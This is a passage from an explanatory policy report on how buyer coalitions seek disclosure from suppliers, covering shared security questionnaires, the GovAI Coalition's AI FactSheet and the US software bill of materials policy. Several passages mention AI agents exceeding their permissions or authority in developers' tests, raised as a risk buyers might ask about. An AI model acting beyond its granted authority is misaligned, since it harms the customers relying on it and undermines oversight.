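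A platform's threat to remove a model would still be weaker than Visa's threat to cut off a merchant. A merchant can't reach Visa cardholders without Visa, but a bank that loses access to Claude through Amazon can buy it from Anthropic directly or through Google. Visa could also lose one merchant out of hundreds without much harm, whereas there are only a few frontier developers, and a platform that dropped one might lose customers to a rival that kept it.

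The platforms have conflicts of interest that card networks don't. Google trains frontier models, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. If Google set conditions for OpenAI, OpenAI could reasonably suspect Google of favoring its own products. An agreement among the platforms to exclude a developer would look even more like a group boycott. The platforms also have less to gain from enforcement. Card fraud costs the networks' member banks money, but a platform would bear little of the harm from a misused model unless customers blamed it for damage to their own systems.

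A public list like Visa's would avoid some of these problems. A platform could show next to each model whether an outside assessor had examined it, and link to the findings. No developer would lose access, and one platform could start without waiting for the others. Each entry would have to name the exact version and safeguards tested. Because developers replace models so often, a yearly certificate would go out of date much faster for a model than for a shop.

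Buyers would also need a reason to consult the list. Visa's rules give banks one by making them responsible for the compliance of the processors they use, and a bank may have to pay if a processor doesn't comply. Cloud customers have no equivalent responsibility for the models they choose. A list would probably influence their choices more if regulators or insurers began asking whether a bank had used a model that no outside assessor had examined.

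## Shared vendor questionnaires and the fatigue they cause

Ordinary buyers can't impose a single security standard on their suppliers, as the card networks could on every shop, so most write or adapt their own security questionnaires. A software company with 200 business customers may have to answer 200 different forms, many with the same questions. Banks, universities and cloud companies have tried to fix this with shared forms, which now include questions about AI. A buyer coalition could use these forms to ask for safety disclosure, but few buyers trust the answers they get.

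### From blank form to filed answer

The Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire comes in several lengths, so a buyer first decides how much it needs to know. According to Wolfia's *What Is a SIG Questionnaire?*, a bank might send the 627-question Core version to a supplier that will hold customer records and the 128-question Lite version to one that won't.

Several people at the supplier may fill in the form, because the person who knows about encryption may know little about privacy law. They attach policies or audit reports, and the buyer scores the answers. Universities that use HECVAT, their sector's shared form, can weight each question separately and mark some controls as non-negotiable. The buyer chases missing answers, asks the supplier to fix serious gaps, and files the form until the next review.

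These assessments are slow. For ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 people who work on supplier risk. ProcessUnity sells software for these assessments. 63% of respondents said that one assessment took their team more than 40 hours. The institute adds in its own summary, *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026), that 60% needed at least four months to complete one. On average, 27% of suppliers never answered, and 43% of the responses needed follow-up or repairs. The average organisation had 2,643 suppliers and assessed only 36% of them.

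These figures are rough. The same respondents reported an average of 12 breaches or security incidents a year caused by suppliers, and 90% had suffered at least one. In Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), only 23% of organisations reported any. The two surveys probably counted different things.

### What 200 separate forms cost

Suppose each of a supplier's 200 customers sends its own form every year, and each form takes 30 hours to answer. The supplier spends 6,000 hours a year on them, which is about three full-time jobs. If the customers agree on a shared form and add only short supplements, the work becomes

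total hours = hours for the shared form + (number of customers × hours per supplement)

These numbers are invented, but they show where the work comes from.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate forms | 200 × 30 | 6,000 |
| Shared form, 3-hour supplements | 60 + 200 × 3 | 660 |
| Shared form, 15-hour supplements | 60 + 200 × 15 | 3,060 |

With three-hour supplements, the supplier saves 89% of its time, and the supplements take up 600 of the remaining 660 hours. Doubling the length of the shared form would add only 60 hours, while making every supplement an hour longer would add 200. A coalition with a new safety question should therefore try to get it into the shared form, where the supplier answers it once. A question that takes two hours to answer could take up to 400 if every customer asks it in different words.

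In practice, the supplier would copy much of its answer from one form to the next. That saves time, but the copied answer may not quite fit the new question.

The shared form saves the buyers much less time. If each of the 200 customers still spends 40 hours reviewing the answers, together they spend 8,000 hours reading nearly the same document. To avoid that, they have to share the review as well as the questions.

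### Sharing the questions, the answers or the review

SIG is a shared set of questions published by Shared Assessments, a membership organisation. The organisation has issued versions since at least 2008 and charges companies $7,000 a year for a licence, according to its *SIG EV Questionnaire*. Shared Assessments says that thousands of organisations use the form.

 That estimate comes from Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook* (2025), which promotes the product.

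The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also shares suppliers' answers, through a public registry called STAR. Its Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) turns its list of cloud security controls into yes/no questions. Suppliers can publish their own answers in the registry for free or pay for an outside audit, according to TrustAtlas' *CSA STAR*. Few suppliers use the third level, continuous auditing. Anyone can read the registry, including people outside the deal.

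Universities built HECVAT, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit. The education technology association EDUCAUSE released it in 2016 with a university security council and two research-network organisations, Internet2 and REN-ISAC. It's free, and more than 250 institutions use it, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide by SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing the form. Universities could once find completed forms through a shared index, but EDUCAUSE and its partners retired it in July 2025, so each university now has to ask for the form again. SaltyCloud says they retired the index because direct exchange keeps outdated answers out of circulation.

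Institutions tend to add questions even to a free shared form. *HECVAT Users List* (Andariese, 2018) describes how Northern Arizona University added 45 questions to the short version, mostly about health and payment data. Carnegie Mellon accepted the standard form but sent extra questions on subjects other than security.

Large American financial companies went furthest by sharing the review itself. In 2017 a group including Bank of America, American Express, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo founded TruSight, according to Finance Director Europe. TruSight examined a supplier once and gave the results to many clients. S&P Global, a data company, agreed to buy TruSight in January 2023 and merged it into its own supplier-risk business, KY3P, which still runs the service.

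TruSight's approach might suit frontier AI better than it suited banking, because a joint assessor would have only a handful of developers to examine, whereas a bank may have thousands of suppliers. The assessor would need to repeat the work for each new model, though, and the developers would have to give it access.

### Do buyers believe the answers?

RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* reports a survey of 154 supplier-risk professionals, about two-thirds of them in finance. Only 34% said they believed suppliers' answers, and 14% were highly confident that suppliers met their security requirements. Respondents were about equally suspicious however many questions they asked. RiskRecon sells security ratings as an alternative to questionnaires, and many respondents had attended its workshops, so the sample may have leaned towards people already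 dissatisfied with questionnaires.

The report describes the survey's most striking figure in two different ways. The text says that 81% of buyers' programmes found that at least three-quarters of their suppliers claimed perfect compliance, but the accompanying chart gives 81% as the share of programmes that rarely require suppliers to fix anything. A supplier might admit to a weakness that the buyer then ignores, so the figure could reflect lenient buyers as well as overconfident suppliers.

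Shared forms were less common than their publishers' claims might suggest. Only 16.5% of respondents used a standard form such as SIG or CAIQ unchanged, while 41.7% had modified one and another 41.7% said they had built their own.

In the 2024 follow-up, 4% of the 112 respondents (four or five people) were highly confident that suppliers' answers matched reality, compared with about 22 people in 2020. The apparent fall may mean little, because these numbers are small and the two surveys seem to have worded the question differently, but confidence was low both times.

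These surveys measure what buyers think of the answers but don't check them against suppliers' actual systems, so they can't show how many answers are false. They also don't prove that fatigue causes the delays and missing replies. A supplier may ignore a form because it has 199 others to answer, or because the customer is too small to matter.

Buyers' limited authority may also contribute. In 2024, 49% of supplier-risk teams could block a new supplier over security concerns, but only 28% could end an existing contract, so for most teams a bad answer at renewal had no automatic consequence.

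### When software fills in the form

Suppliers can now have AI write their answers. Aguardic sells a tool that drafts replies to a customer's AI questionnaire, with references to recognised frameworks. Aguardic says the replies describe controls that "become live once your workspace is set up", so a supplier that sent the draft before finishing that setup would be describing safeguards it didn't yet have.

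Buyers are automating too. ProcessUnity offers a feature that reads a supplier's documents and drafts answers to as many as 209 questions about its controls. A KPMG (2026) survey found that more than half of organisations were exploring AI for supplier-risk work, though only a quarter found it very effective.

These are product descriptions and users' opinions, not tests of accuracy. But if a tool cut the time per form from 30 hours to one, the supplier in the invented example would spend 200 hours on separate forms instead of 6,000, and the case for a shared form would be much weaker. The buyer would also have less reason to treat a detailed answer as a sign that somebody at the supplier had looked into the question.

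Some buyers have started to ask for more than well-written answers. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) warns suppliers against "magical or generic oversight". A supplier that writes "human in the loop" must support that claim with a specific role, control or piece of evidence.

### JPMorgan asks for better evidence

In April 2025 JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to isolate some of them (Opet, 2025). He accused software companies of rushing out features at the expense of security and asked for "continuous, demonstrable evidence" that their controls worked, instead of reliance on annual compliance checks.

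The letter doesn't mention questionnaires, but a form that a supplier fills in once a year is an obvious example of what Opet was criticising. JPMorganChase's later statement, *Modernizing third-party risk management*, explicitly calls for replacing manual document reviews with machine-readable evidence, including "ingredient lists" for software and AI components.

The letter discusses AI mainly as a fast-growing kind of service that could expose a customer's data, and gives the example of an AI calendar tool with access to company email. It urges rejecting insecure ways of connecting software until better ones exist, but sets no deadline and names no penalty. Some readers took it for a demand about AI. *Infrastructure for Trust* (Buckley, 2025) stated that JPMorgan now required suppliers to document their training data, model development and fairness assessments, but the letter contains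 no such requirement.

JPMorgan hasn't replaced its own rules with a shared standard, either. It helped found TruSight, but in December 2025 it published its own updated minimum requirements for suppliers.

A frontier developer could meet Opet's demand by publishing misbehaviour rates for each new version as it is released.

### What the new AI questions cover

SIG added an AI section in its 2024 edition. According to Mitratech's *SIG 2026*, the 2026 edition added links to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and covers data collection, training, deployment and bias monitoring. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance released a new 320-question version of its AI questionnaire in June 2026. The underlying controls cover security, bias checks and assessments of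 an AI system's effects on society.

HECVAT 4, released in February 2025, has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI. The AI questions appear only if the supplier says its product uses AI or will within 12 months. SaltyCloud's guide describes 22 topics they cover, apart from a general description of what the AI does.

A second list comes from GovRAMP, an organisation that reviews the security of cloud products for American public bodies. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) contains 30 questions for its government members to choose from. The table sorts both lists by subject.

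| Subject | HECVAT topics | GovRAMP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Data, security and supply chain | 13 | 13 |
| What the AI can do, its risks, and ways to restrain it | 5 | 7 |
| Governance, documents and product changes | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 22 | 30 |

The sorting involves some judgement. For example, a switch that turns the AI off counts here as a restraint but could also count as security. But under any reasonable sorting, data and security take up much more space than model behaviour.

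The questions about behaviour mostly concern the product's settings. HECVAT covers limits on what a language model can access, restrictions on the tools it can use, and human approval for sensitive actions. GovRAMP's list includes a question about whether the AI can carry out actions or only summarise text. These questions are sensible and relevant to the risk that an agent will exceed its authority. But neither list has a question specifically about the results of tests for dangerous capabilities or misbehaviour, so a supplier could answer every question honestly without revealing how often its agent broke the rules in testing.

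The supplier may not know this itself if its product runs on another company's model. GovRAMP allows for this by advising its members to request existing documents, such as a model card, rather than ask suppliers to "complete another form". That saves work but produces no new disclosure.

Meanwhile, individual buyers keep adding their own AI questionnaires, as they did with security questionnaires. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, uses the nine-page *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) on top of its security and privacy reviews. The questionnaire covers copyright, bias and environmental impact, among other subjects. Purdue University has its own AI form even though universities already share a questionnaire, HECVAT.

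### The case for keeping shared forms

A shared form can still save a lot of work when buyers make few changes to it. The University of Massachusetts system encourages AI suppliers to keep a completed HECVAT ready because it speeds up the whole contract process. Small suppliers benefit most, since they can't afford to employ staff just to answer customers' questions.

Shared forms also give buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary. SIG links its questions to dozens of laws and standards, including the US bank regulators' guidance on suppliers, so a bank can see which of its duties an answer helps to meet. Nothing comparable exists for model behaviour. Two developers could report how often their agents exceeded their permissions but use different tasks and definitions of a violation. A shared form could settle those definitions so buyers could compare the results. It would also be one of the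 legally safer ways for a coalition to cooperate.

Finally, a written answer records what the supplier claimed on a given date. SIG lets users lock a completed form so that nobody can change it. If the contract makes the answers binding, a false one is a breach, and the buyer may be able to claim damages or end the contract. This could deter false answers even when the buyer cannot check them at the time.

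The deterrent works only if the developer's answer is specific enough to be proved wrong. A developer that ran one careless test could truthfully say, "We test our models for misaligned behaviour." An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as "This version exceeded its permissions in 4 of 1,000 test runs", against the developer's records.

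## A public-sector coalition that questioned AI vendors

American cities and counties share a form specifically for AI products, and researchers have scored vendors' answers. The GovAI Coalition, the group behind the form, is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether buyers can get disclosure by asking together.

The coalition began because companies were hesitant to answer when San José staff asked on their own in 2023 how AI products handled privacy and data. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, other public bodies had the same concerns, and about 50 of them met that November. Andrews (2026) reports in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* that more than 900 agencies had joined by April 2026. The City of San José's *Join the Coalition* publicly lists over 600 of them, from Los Angeles County to the Live Oak Cemetery District.

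### How an agency uses the FactSheet

The coalition published its form, the AI FactSheet, in March 2024. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data, performance, biases and likely errors. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) compares the answers to the nutrition facts on a food packet. A procurement officer requires the form during a purchase, and the official responsible for AI reviews it. A vendor can also file one unprompted in the coalition's registry, where agencies browse for products. The coalition also offers its members a contract addendum that requires a vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date.

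Members don't have to do any of this. In early slides, the GovAI Coalition planned to announce publicly that members expect a FactSheet from vendors, but added that "formal agency adoption is optional". San José only encourages vendors that join the coalition to submit one. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), however, describes the FactSheet as a requirement in practice for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members.

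Few vendors seem to have felt obliged to complete the form. The coalition aimed to have 200 FactSheets in its registry by March 2025. Five months later, slides from the GovAI Coalition (2025) put the number at "50+", although membership had grown from about 150 agencies to 850 since the form came out. Some vendors may have sent their answers directly to an agency without filing them in the registry, so the total number completed is probably higher. Still, each new member was another buyer that might ask for the form, but vendors faced no greater consequences for ignoring it.

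The coalition had more success getting buyers to word their questions the same way. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, from March 2025, keeps the coalition's questions almost unchanged. A vendor that has already answered them can reuse its answers, which spares it some of the questionnaire fatigue that banks' separate forms cause.

### What vendors wrote

Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers separately scored the FactSheet answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure) and settled disagreements by discussion. The Center for Democracy & Technology had designed the scale to assess how open public bodies and their suppliers are about AI.

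Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, seven got the top score, 10 the middle one and 22 the lowest. One low scorer disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Many vendors left the question about their responsible-AI strategy blank or supplied a broken link.

Vendors disclosed even less about performance. None got the top score, and 21 reported no results (the paper also gives this figure as 22). Of those 21, 18 named a metric, such as accuracy, but gave no number. The vendors that reported results all used private test data, so a city couldn't repeat the tests or fairly compare two products.

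One office chatbot vendor claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback. The table shows this answer next to an invented one that a city could use.

| What a city needs to know | The vendor's answer | An informative answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor measured | "High accuracy" | The share of replies that two city employees judged correct |
| What it tested on | "Internal validation tests" | 1,000 real questions from staff in three cities, none of them used to build the product |
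| The result | Not given | 870 correct, 90 wrong, 40 unanswered |
| Where the product did worst | Not given | Questions about pensions, with 71% correct |
| Who ran the test, and when | Not given | A university laboratory, in May 2026 |
| Which version it tested | Not given | Version 3.1, with the name and version of the underlying model |

The coalition had given vendors an example of a fuller answer. Its *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, another version of the form, includes answers from a fictitious company that makes sound-classification software. The company names its dataset, explains how it divided the data between training and testing, and reports three scores. It also admits that most of its recordings are of voices and music and that it hasn't evaluated the bias this might cause. But it doesn't state who ran the tests or when, so even this example might have missed the top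 score.

It's hard to tell from these scores how much the FactSheet achieved, because Kuehnert and colleagues had no comparison group of vendors that hadn't been asked to complete it. The 17 vendors that gave some useful information about training data might have given it anyway. The nearest thing to a baseline is an older study that Kuehnert and colleagues cite, in which Brauneis and Goodman requested records from 42 American agencies and found that the agencies consistently lacked such basic facts about their own systems. That suggests the FactSheet may have helped, though the products and the period were different.

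A better comparison may now be possible in San Francisco, where a city law requires departments and vendors to answer 22 standard questions. The city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* records the answers. Scoring them on the same scale would give some idea of whether a legal requirement produces better disclosure than a request.

The sample is also small. The vendors interviewed had between one and 200 employees, and all had chosen to take part in the coalition. Companies that stayed away would probably have disclosed less. Kuehnert and colleagues don't report whether any frontier developer filed a FactSheet.

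### Why the answers were thin

Many vendors treated the FactSheet as an advertisement. The registry is public and searchable, so the form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Another answered the performance question with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which a city could use to estimate how much labour it might save but not how many of the reports were wrong. Some buyers welcomed this approach. One city finance specialist reported not caring about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem.

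Vendors also worried that competitors would see their answers. Public records laws let anyone request documents a government holds, and one vendor feared that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another refused to describe its methods because they were its "edge".

Secrecy better explains why vendors were silent about training than why they left out test results. One vendor reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%, and it's hard to see what a competitor could copy from that. Other vendors more likely left out their results because the numbers looked bad or nobody had measured them.

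The coalition's review gives vendors little reason to improve their answers. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, it mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete, not that the answers are accurate or technically sound. "High accuracy" and "79.5%" both count as complete answers. Each agency must then judge the answers itself, often without the expertise to do so. A vendor that reports 79.5% accuracy may therefore lose a sale to one that measured nothing, the opposite of what economists' theory of voluntary disclosure predicts. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from its FactSheet alone, and recommend adding independent audits, trial projects and testing.

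### Where the request stops

Some vendors told the researchers that they couldn't answer because they didn't know, not because they were unwilling. Many build their products on another company's model and can't see what data went into it, what licences cover that data, or how the model works internally. Several interviewees suggested changing the form, for example by letting vendors pick from a list of common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

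This gap matters more than the others for anyone hoping to influence frontier developers. A coalition could reduce marketing language by asking stricter questions, and ease companies' fear of competitors by keeping their answers confidential. Neither would help if the company filling in the form doesn't have the information.

Suppose a city buys a chatbot for building permits from a company with 40 employees, and the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. The company knows what instructions it gave the model, which documents it added and how well the product handles questions about permits, while OpenAI knows how it trained the model and how often the model exceeded its authority in tests. The city sends its FactSheet to the company, which can attach OpenAI's public system card. But OpenAI never sees the city's questions, so it never has to decide whether to answer them.

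The wording of the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* adds to the problem. Its question about the model calls for only a general description, and "large language model" is one of the suggested answers. A vendor can complete the form without naming the model's developer, and the city then wouldn't know whose system card to read.

Nor does the form have a question about dangerous capabilities or about agents that exceed their authority. That fits the usual division of labour between levels of government. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, observed that national governments lead on catastrophic risk while local ones tend to deal with everyday uses of AI. (One author of that article worked for San José.)

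The coalition's size gives it little influence over a developer it never contacts. If 900 agencies buy from 300 small software companies, the developer sees 300 modest accounts and has no reason to connect them with the coalition. Larger purchases can reduce the number of companies between an agency and the developer. In July 2025, San Francisco, a coalition member, announced that it would give nearly 30,000 city workers Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which uses the same technology as ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft is still an intermediary between the city and OpenAI, but it can probably get answers that a company with 40 employees can't.

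Flow-down clauses are one way to get questions to the developer of an underlying model. An easier first step would be to add the model's name and version to the FactSheet. The coalition could then count how many of its members' products depend on each developer and question that developer directly. One set of answers would cover every vendor that builds on the same model.

### What a conversation can add

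Kuehnert and colleagues are more positive about what happens after a vendor fills in the form. Vendors and officials both described the form as the start of a working relationship in which more information comes out. One vendor wrote that it dealt with algorithmic bias through a "mandatory human review process". That is a weak answer, but a city can follow up by asking who does the review and what they check. An official recalled that another vendor gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that nobody was trying to catch it out.

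Ravit Dotan, one of the paper's four authors, summarizes it for her newsletter in techbetter's *New research*. Her main advice is that agencies should judge a completed form by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation, and should not expect a vendor to reveal everything right away.

The advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about the forms. It comes from interviews with people already active in the coalition, where the researchers also volunteered. The researchers didn't compare what vendors wrote on the form with what they disclosed later, so nobody knows how much more vendors disclosed in the conversations.

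A frontier developer would also have less reason than a small vendor to talk to buyers. One city contract may provide much of a small vendor's income, but a city's spending on AI models makes almost no difference to OpenAI. A frontier developer may have many millions of customers, including individual subscribers, and can't build a relationship with each one.

Anthropic could afford enough staff to talk regularly with all its large customers. An hour every three months with each of the 11,900 or so that spend at least $100,000 a year would take 47,600 hours a year, or about 25 full-time employees. It would be harder to find 25 people who understand the safety tests well enough to answer questions about them, since most such people are busy running the tests. Many small towns would spend too little to be included.

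Other cities and the public would learn nothing from what a developer told San José in confidence. The developer might say little even to San José, because public records law applies to what it tells a city, just as it does to a small vendor's FactSheet.

The approach would transfer better if a few representatives spoke to each developer on behalf of all the members and published what they learned. The coalition could build on the weekly meetings it already holds between vendors and public buyers, but it lacks money for experts. It is becoming an independent non-profit, and a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation will fund the change, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Even if the coalition could spend the whole grant on salaries, it could probably hire only one person qualified to question a developer about its test results.

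## The US software bill of materials policy, from order to repeal

The GovAI Coalition mostly just asked companies for information, but the US federal government could refuse to use software from companies that didn't provide it. In 2022 it told its agencies to use commercial software only if the producer signed a statement about how it developed the software. Agencies could also demand a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software's components. The government cancelled the policy in January 2026, but work on SBOMs has continued.

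### What an SBOM contains

Most software includes components that its developers did not write, so a flaw in one component can affect thousands of products. One such flaw, Log4Shell, was found in the logging component Log4j in 2021. *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company with an SBOM for every product could search the files for the faulty version. Without SBOMs, a company had to investigate each product or ask its supplier.

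The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set out seven fields every SBOM should contain. The table shows these fields for one component of deepface, an open-source face-recognition project. The entries come from an example file in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Minimum field | What it records | Entry in the deepface file |
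|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who created the component | Tim Esler, listed as the component's author |
| Component name | What the supplier calls it | facenet-pytorch |
| Version | Which release the software uses | 2.5.3 |
| Other unique identifiers | A code for looking it up in databases | pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3 |
| Dependency relationship | What includes what | deepface includes facenet-pytorch |
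| Author of SBOM data | Who made the list | Generated with the tool cdxgen |
| Timestamp | When they made it | 17 October 2024 |

A buyer can't tell from the file whether facenet-pytorch is safe. The buyer has to look up the component in a database of known flaws and interpret the result. The Department of Commerce notes that a long list of flaws can even be a good sign, because it may mean that researchers are examining the component closely.

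### What agencies had to collect

The policy followed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached government agencies through a supplier's software updates. In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 (Federal Register, 2021), directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to issue guidance on secure software development. The guidance had to cover ten subjects. One was giving purchasers a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each product, and another was attestation, in which a supplier signs a statement that it follows secure practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, would then make agencies follow the guidance.

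Researchers often call this an SBOM mandate. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Compliance* that the order mandated SBOMs in federal software purchasing, and Novikov and colleagues describe it similarly. The order can be read that way, but OMB's instructions to agencies did not mandate SBOMs.

Those instructions came sixteen months later in memo M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. OMB's director, Young (2022), told agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using software developed or substantially updated since the memo's date. No outsider had to check the statement, although an agency could require an independent assessment of critical software. Young wrote only that an agency "may" require an SBOM.

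| Document | Signed statement of secure development | SBOM |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028, May 2021 | A subject for guidance that agencies would have to follow | Another such subject |
| M-22-18, September 2022 | Compulsory, with exceptions | Each agency decides |
| M-23-16, June 2023 | Compulsory, with later deadlines and more exemptions | No change |
| M-26-05, January 2026 | Each agency decides | Each agency decides |

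The SBOM column hardly changes between 2022 and 2026. A producer that signed the statement confirmed, among other things, that it kept records of where its code came from, but it had to show those records only if an agency asked.

### Delays and exemptions

M-22-18 gave agencies 270 days, until 11 June 2023, to collect statements about critical software. Two days before that deadline, Young postponed it in a second memo, M-23-16. The standard form that producers would sign was still a draft, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Extends Timeline for Collection of Software Attestation Forms* (2023). Agencies would have three months from the form's approval to collect statements for critical software and six months for all other software.

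A producer that couldn't sign the whole statement could list the practices it didn't follow, explain how it limited the risk, and submit a plan for adopting those practices. Under the second memo, the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension, and had to stop using the software if it found the producer's documents unsatisfactory. This threatened producers with lost business, which the GovAI Coalition's form did not. A producer could choose to publish a statement it had signed in full, but neither it nor the agency could publish the documents describing the gaps.

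*Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) exempted agencies from needing a statement for software that anyone could download for free, such as a web browser, because its users have no chance to negotiate with the producer. This exemption would matter for AI because a free chatbot would raise the same problem.

Agencies also didn't need statements from the makers of components inside a product. Young reasoned that the producer of the finished product was best placed to make sure it was secure. That reasoning is sensible for a small piece of code that the producer can inspect or replace, but it would work less well for a chatbot built on a frontier model, for the same reason that small vendors couldn't complete the GovAI Coalition's form.

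### What researchers found in the files

Three studies suggest how common and how reliable SBOMs were by 2025, at least in open-source software.

Novikov and colleagues looked for SBOMs that projects had published for practical purposes, such as checking for flaws or managing licences. They left out files made for research or for testing SBOM software. Of 26,823 GitHub repositories, most of them among the most popular in their programming language, only 152 had a practical SBOM. This share, about one in 176, may be slightly too high because the team found 198 of the repositories by searching specifically for SBOMs. A project could also give its SBOM to customers without publishing it.

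The 152 repositories contained 620 SBOMs, with an average quality score of 7.07 out of 10. The scoring tool checks whether a file has the right fields in the right format, not whether the entries are true. A file that omitted half the components could still score well if it described the other half properly.

GitHub can generate an SBOM automatically for many of the projects it hosts. Bhuiyan and colleagues collected 10,000 of these files, 1,000 for each of ten programming languages, and found that none had all seven minimum fields. Every file lacked the suppliers' names. One change to GitHub's tool could fix this, so it is less serious than 10,000 separate failures. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft's tool named a supplier for between 62% and 93% of components, depending on the language.

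Missing version numbers can cause more trouble for a buyer. Only 30% of the GitHub files for Python projects gave a version for every component the project used directly, compared with 99% for Swift. Bhuiyan and colleagues give the example of setuptools, a Python component. A database search for version 77.0.3 returned two known flaws, while a search without a version returned six, so a buyer without the version number couldn't tell which ones applied.

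They also checked the accuracy of the lists for 600 projects by working out which components each project used. For Python projects, GitHub's tool found 57% of the components on average, and 34% of the entries it listed were correct. For JavaScript projects, it found 87% of the components, and 88% of its entries were correct. The JavaScript sample included only projects that already kept an exact record of their components, which made the components easier to identify.

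Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 projects in October 2024 and repeated the test a year later with newer versions, producing 55,444 files. They scored how closely each pair of tools matched on a project's components. The average match was 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python. Some of the mismatch came from differences in format, such as whether a file lists the main product alongside its components. But even older and newer versions of the same tool matched by only about 50% on average.

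All six tools filled in every field that the file formats require. Wang and colleagues call this a dangerous "illusion of completeness", because a file can pass an automatic format check while leaving out most of what the buyer needs. For instance, if a tool leaves Log4j out of a hospital's SBOM by mistake, the hospital may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

These studies can't show whether the federal policy worked, because they don't compare suppliers before and after 2022 and they cover open-source projects, most of which probably never sold anything to the government. They do show that a government can define a minimum standard years before the available tools can reliably meet it.

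### Did agencies ask for the files, and read them?

Evidence about suppliers and buyers is thinner. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy. That figure doesn't separate organisations that send SBOMs to customers from those that only intend to make them. Novikov and colleagues, citing other research, say industry adoption is limited.

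At least one large agency delayed collecting the signed statements. The Department of Veterans Affairs said in *Software Security*, a page for vendors, that it would collect them once the government had finalised a related change to its purchasing rules. Vendors didn't have to provide any documents until the department notified them.

Young recognized that agencies would have to do more than collect documents. In M-22-18, she gave them 180 days to work out what training their staff needed to review the statements and supporting evidence. She also planned a shared government repository so that one agency could reuse an SBOM another had already obtained. This would have spared suppliers repeated requests, but someone would still have had to examine each file and act on it.

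Similarly, a bank that receives a new misbehaviour rate for an AI agent every month needs a rule for when to restrict the agent's permissions, and someone whose job is to apply it.

### The argument over the repeal

In January 2026, OMB's new director, Vought, cancelled both of Young's memos with *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He wrote that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own risks and neglected insecure hardware.

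SAFECode, a software industry group that promotes secure development, replied in defence of the signed attestation rather than SBOMs. It said the attestation hadn't been "especially burdensome", because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and only had to state that it did. SAFECode's main complaint had been that the form covered too few of NIST's recommended practices.

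SAFECode's case is fairly convincing for large software companies. Young had encouraged them to write statements that covered whole product lines and that every agency could accept, so one signature could cover many purchases. The work may have been harder for small suppliers without a formal security programme, but they were also the ones whose habits the policy was most likely to change.

The charge of burdensome accounting applies more to the agencies than to the suppliers. Agencies had to list all the software the policy covered, collect and store the statements, review plans from producers that couldn't sign, and ask OMB for extensions. Vought kept one of the larger tasks, since agencies must still maintain a complete inventory of their software, and now of their hardware too.

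Vought reasonably called the policy unproven, but he offered no evidence that it had failed. OMB had planned to count the products that did not meet the requirements, but neither Vought nor SAFECode cites such figures. Even those figures would have measured compliance, not whether government software had become harder to hack.

The repeal also replaced uniform requirements with separate ones at each agency, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). SAFECode fears that suppliers will now spend time on custom paperwork for each agency instead of on security. If that happens, the repeal, which was meant to cut paperwork, will have recreated the problem that shared vendor questionnaires were supposed to solve.

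### What outlived the policy

Agencies can still use the attestation form and write contracts that require a producer to supply an SBOM on request. Vought added that, for cloud services, the SBOM should describe the software running when customers use the service.

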